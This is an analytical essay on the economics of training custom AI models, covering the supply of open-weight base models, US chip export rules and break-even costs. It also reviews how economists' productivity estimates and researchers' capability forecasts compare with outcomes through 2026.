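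Training is probably rarer still. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI, told Sawers' readers that a tiny group of companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the maker of the programming tool Cursor, were training models more than ever. Voss said everyone else was improving the instructions and software around a general model. Since then, accounting firm EY and Ramp itself have begun tuning Nvidia's open models to read financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

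Providers disagree about how much demand there will be for custom models. OpenAI is leaving the business. The data company Snowflake entered it with a service for tuning open-weight models, described in *Cortex Training*. Thinking Machines Lab started Tinker with 14 models and added more than 20 in its first year. In November 2026 Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, agreed to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, which helps businesses train their own models. Palo Alto Networks wouldn't spend that much on a market it expected to vanish, but it is buying a service for businesses that find training hard.

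### Where the base models come from

As OpenAI withdraws, customers who want to train a custom model depend more on open-weight models, and the best of those are nearly all Chinese. Bridgewater, Thomson Reuters and Cursor all built on the Chinese models Qwen or Kimi. Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, in early 2025 and 63% in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

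Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) found that some organisations can't use these models for branding or compliance reasons. Others may lose the option. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions. Moonshot has said its gains came from changes to the model's design. @IT reports that the White House also hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, and that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions by the end of that week. Licences are tightening too. Alibaba lets anyone use the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 commercially, but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

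A US chip rule will mainly hold back the pretraining of new base models. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. That is plenty for fine-tuning, but repeating Inkling's training run on 750 H100s would take nearly two years at 25% of their peak speed.

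Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains mostly on rented chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that if Moonshot loses them all, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not arrive until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late, partly because American companies have become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

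Anyone can still run a model they have already downloaded, unless a ban forbids it. Owners of custom models risk getting the next base model late or not at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier at release, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 175 days behind, according to Raschka's measurements, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). An American firm that had to give up Chinese models would lose a few months of progress but could still tune a capable model. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the Chinese developers' lag could grow to nine months.

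### What a plateau would change

For general skills, a firm can compare these delays directly with the benefit of training. Suppose tuning is worth seven months of general progress, as Thomson Reuters claims. If the open-weight base is four months behind the frontier when it is released, and the firm takes three months to train and test its version, the custom model will match the best general model on the day it is finished. If the base is nine months behind, the custom model will be five months behind when it is finished.

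A plateau would make this race easier. If general models improved at half the speed, a seven-month advantage would last fourteen months, and open-weight developers would have time to catch up with the best closed models. The effect is largest for expensive projects. If the useful life of a $40 million model rises from six months to two years, the monthly cost of building it falls from $6.7 million to $1.7 million. For the bank's $15,000 chatbot, the same change lowers the break-even volume only from 118,000 questions a month to 71,000, because hosting makes up most of the remaining cost.

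Rapid progress also helps people who want custom models. They get better open-weight models to start from and agents that can do more of the training, which lowers U. Firms that already have their data and tests in order can then retrain cheaply on each new base model.

A plateau could even hurt custom models that exist mainly to save money. Developers who couldn't compete on capability would probably compete harder on price, and the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling fast. According to Business Standard, the price of answers from a model comparable to GPT-4 fell from $20 per million tokens three years ago to 40 cents in 2026, or about 3.7 times a year. If the price of the bank's 4-cent answer fell that much in a year and hosting prices stayed the same, the break-even volume would rise from 86,000 questions a month to about 320,000. Hosting would get cheaper too, so the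 true rise would be smaller. Falling prices matter less to Bridgewater, because its investors wanted a model that was right at least 80% of the time and no general model they tried was that accurate.

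## What economists and researchers predicted, and how it turned out

A firm that trains its own model is betting on how quickly general models will improve. It can consult many published forecasts, some about what AI will be able to do, some about how soon people will use it, and some about how much it will add to economic output. A forecaster can expect both very fast progress in capability and ordinary economic growth without contradiction.

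Suppose AI in 2030 can do 20% of all work at half the cost, but firms have adopted it for only a quarter of that work. Total costs fall by 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 2.5%. Over five years that adds about half a percentage point a year to growth, which is substantial but not revolutionary.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), the amount an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. He relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks a little cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving on them. *AI Economics* (2026) writes this as a product of four factors:

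TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth giving to AI × labour's share of costs × saving in labour per task

Acemoglu used 19.9% for the first factor, from a study of which tasks language models could speed up. For the second he used 23%, from a study of computer vision, a different technology. Labour makes up about 53.5% of costs, and early experiments with chatbots suggested a saving of 27%. Multiplying these gives 0.66%, the upper limit in the working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, for what AI would add to TFP over ten years. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft had 0.71%, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Harder tasks depend on context and often have no objective measure of success.

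The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If 40% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth giving to AI and the saving is 40%, the same formula gives 4.3% over ten years, more than six times as much. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's method to a wider range of occupations and projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

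At least one of Acemoglu's inputs already looks low. His first two factors imply that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. By mid-2025, 5.7% of American working hours involved generative AI, according to Mint (2026). The two measures differ, since people can use AI for an hour without saving money, but use has grown considerably since then.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, above all research. If AI helped more fields to make discoveries with computers, productivity growth might double even if nobody's existing tasks got much cheaper. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider only recent models such as GPT-4. Acemoglu's figure is therefore close to an estimate of what AI would add if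 capability had levelled off around 2024, and it gives no reason to expect a plateau.

### Productivity in 2026

American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 2.1% over the year (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, 2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

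The timing makes it hard to credit AI with much of the faster productivity growth. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, dates the faster growth from mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far, and that the faster growth mostly has older causes.

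Syverson also compared industries. Those that had adopted AI most by 2025 tended to show a larger improvement in their contribution to productivity growth, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail was the main exception, with a large improvement and little AI adoption. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, though Syverson warns against excluding an industry just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

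Early in 2026, Mint put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at about 2.7% and argued that AI had entered a "harvest phase", according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (2026). He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. The official figure, as revised in November, is 2.3%, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Mint's estimate was therefore 0.4 points too low and Brynjolfsson's 0.4 points too high, and each error was in the direction its maker's argument would suggest.

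Brynjolfsson's harvest phase comes from the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Syverson and Daniel Rock. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because accountants don't count the redesign as output. If the new methods later let the same 100 people make 120 units a day, productivity jumps. Syverson and his co-authors found that, with other technologies, productivity could be understated in this way for more than a decade. The idea is plausible, but it makes the optimistic case hard to refute in the meantime, because it fits both slow and fast growth.

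Mint estimated AI's contribution directly. The share of working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive in those extra hours, it adds 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points to productivity growth, roughly four to seven times Acemoglu's yearly figure. But Mint called the estimate "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

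Studies of firms found similar results. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. The executives reported widespread but shallow use of AI, and they perceived larger productivity gains than were measured.

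Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now sees some effect of AI on productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports that Furman now agrees with Brynjolfsson, but Furman himself is more cautious in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), describing a small and debatable gain. He estimates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because America imports most of the equipment. Adding the stock market boom brings this to 0.6%, but neither figure measures what people produce by using AI.

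These productivity statistics can't yet test Acemoglu's forecast. In November the government revised second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times as large as the yearly effect he predicted. The statistics are an even worse test of whether models are levelling off, because a much better model adds little to output until firms change how they work.

### The same questions for economists, AI experts and superforecasters

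The most thorough survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), separates AI capability from its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked the same questions of 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting contests) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the organisers paid experts $100 an hour.

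Everyone considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses every freelance programmer, and it surpasses people at most other mental and physical tasks, with robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

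| Average or median answer | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

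Economists gave the rapid-progress scenario a 14% chance, so their overall growth forecasts partly reflect doubt that it will happen. But even when they assumed it would, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, which is below the average for 1951 to 1973. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that economists most often explained this by how long electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips.

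Forecasters disagreed more than the medians show. For 2045 to 2049 in the rapid case, the typical economist's range was 1% to 7% growth. Some AI experts expected well over 10%. In theoretical models that Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed in 2023, growth that fast could happen if AI automates both production and research and each speeds up the other.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who modelled that kind of loop inside AI companies, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different capabilities, but Karger and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy. When economists were told to assume the same rapid progress, their forecasts spread out, although Cunningham's argument implies they should have been similar. Combining all the economists' uncertainty, the 80% range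 for economic growth up to 2030 was 0.7% to 4.6% without any assumption and 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the wide range of published estimates largely to whether the forecaster expects human-level AI. This seems to contradict the survey, but both can be right. Acemoglu's calculation and the explosive-growth models assume different levels of AI capability, while the survey respondents disagreed even about the effects of the same level.

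Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known ones, such as Nobel winners. The percentages for the three descriptions need to be interpreted carefully because the question asked which one a panel of experts would choose. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct how it reported a similarly framed question in another survey, described in its *Introducing LEAP*.

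The slow description already looks too cautious, at least about programming, four years before its date. METR estimated a 27-hour time horizon for public models in November, which is more than three working days. This doesn't establish that the world is on the moderate path, because freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks and the descriptions also cover robots.

### What AI researchers expect

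In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. The question had no date and didn't cover how fast AI would improve. It was also unclear whether "current approaches" included training models to reason, which was six months old as a product. Someone who expected several new methods and very rapid progress could therefore have given the same answer as someone who expected AI to stall. Sceptics still often cite the result as evidence of a coming plateau.

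In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The previous survey, a year earlier, had put the 50% date at 2060. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the date for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

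The gap between 2047, the forecast for tasks, and 2116, the forecast for occupations, is peculiar. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires firms to deploy AI as well as build it, but respondents were asked to consider only whether automating each occupation would be feasible. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation. Asking about occupations instead of tasks therefore moved the answer by 69 years, several times as much as a year of startling progress did. These dates are best read as a rough sign of which way opinion is moving.

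O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because they should already have made any revision they can foresee. A shift of 30 years in six suggests that the early forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. It could also mean that different people now answer the question, or that later forecasters are following a fashion.

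### Forecasts that have come due

Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has few resolved forecasts by which to judge forecasters. One exception is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The 2.3% forecast now looks overconfident, although a single surprise isn't enough to discredit it.

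The most accurate forecasts of a plateau were the short-term ones. In March 2024 Gary Marcus predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 that year, a price war and no massive advance. Prices did fall, many companies caught up with GPT-4, and GPT-5 didn't appear. But that September OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, which used the method behind much of the next advance. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, which described OpenAI's following year fairly well. People who inferred that AI as a whole would stall were wrong by the end of 2025, and so were the University of Pennsylvania researchers whose S-shaped curve had a ceiling of a few hours.

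Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, has been wrong in both directions within one year. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours.

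She argued that very long tasks are mostly bundles of shorter ones. Several people can work on a month's programming at once, but not on an hour of debugging. An agent that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore manage a project of any length, with some copies planning the work and others doing it. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply.

METR's November figure is much closer to her first guess. At the current pace, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of December and wouldn't reach 100 hours until mid-2027. The comparison is imperfect because METR used new tasks and its figure excludes unreleased models. Still, she seems to have given too much weight to one noisy measurement. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research by the end of the year. It hasn't, which is the outcome she considered 90% likely.

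In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic, but it was not true of programmers in general by September 2025. His forecast was more accurate about what the models could do than about how quickly other people would use them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arriving in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Those dates are only now approaching, but Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in late 2025 that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that around 2030 was more likely.

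The scenario also predicts how much AI will speed up AI research, which can be checked against METR's study of Anthropic. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's figures imply that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.6 times as fast by October. The two measures aren't quite the same, and METR calls its estimate very uncertain. If it is about right, actual progress is perhaps half a year or more behind the scenario and would need a sudden jump to catch up. The scenario has still been a better guide to 2026 than a plateau forecast.

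Other people have changed their forecasts before they could be tested. In 2025 Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu, who expected it somewhat sooner, explained that over ten years AI had gained a major ability (playing complex games, then language, then reasoning) about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He said AI still lacked several abilities, such as staying coherent through a long task, and the world could afford only another three or four tenfold increases in compute.

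Part of that argument now looks wrong, because staying coherent for longer didn't need another thousandfold increase in compute. The time horizon has grown more than tenfold since the interview, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from modest training runs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029.

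Patel's forecast changed more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. He may be right, but mathematics is a risky basis for forecasting every other field because its answers are easy to check.

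Of the forecasts here that can already be scored, the Olympiad odds, the Pennsylvania ceiling and the old seven-month doubling time all implied slower progress than occurred. Amodei's forecast was too fast, and Cotra's revised forecast almost certainly is too. Marcus's predictions for 2024 and Cotra's first guess were about right. This sample is small and hand-picked, since people remember striking failures, but it gives little support to the view that capability forecasts are usually too optimistic.

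### Forecasts about custom models

Forecasts about custom models are harder to judge because most lack a date or a clear measure. Clément Delangue expects tens of millions of people to train and run their own models, but he gives no deadline. In late 2025 he warned that the bubble in large language models might burst within a year, but the largest data-centre owners raised their investment in 2026.

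Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues made a more precise forecast, giving at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could download a language model and fine-tune it without help. Agents were doing this in PostTrainBench by March 2026, though their models were usually worse than the ones the original developers release for free. The forecast was about right or a little slow on whether an agent could do the task at all, but it didn't cover whether anyone would want the resulting model.

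In April 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general ones. Carollo and colleagues cite data from the expense platform Ramp in which fewer than 6% of businesses pay for services associated with open models, which are the usual starting point for custom models. But on marketplaces that serve heavy users, open models already process a large share of the tokens. Gartner could therefore be right by volume if a few companies run small models billions of times, even if most businesses never train a model.

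In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does, by doing it and being corrected. Companies could then get a custom model without preparing examples or managing a training run. A bank, for example, could teach a model its own way of settling disputed payments by having it work alongside the staff for a few months.
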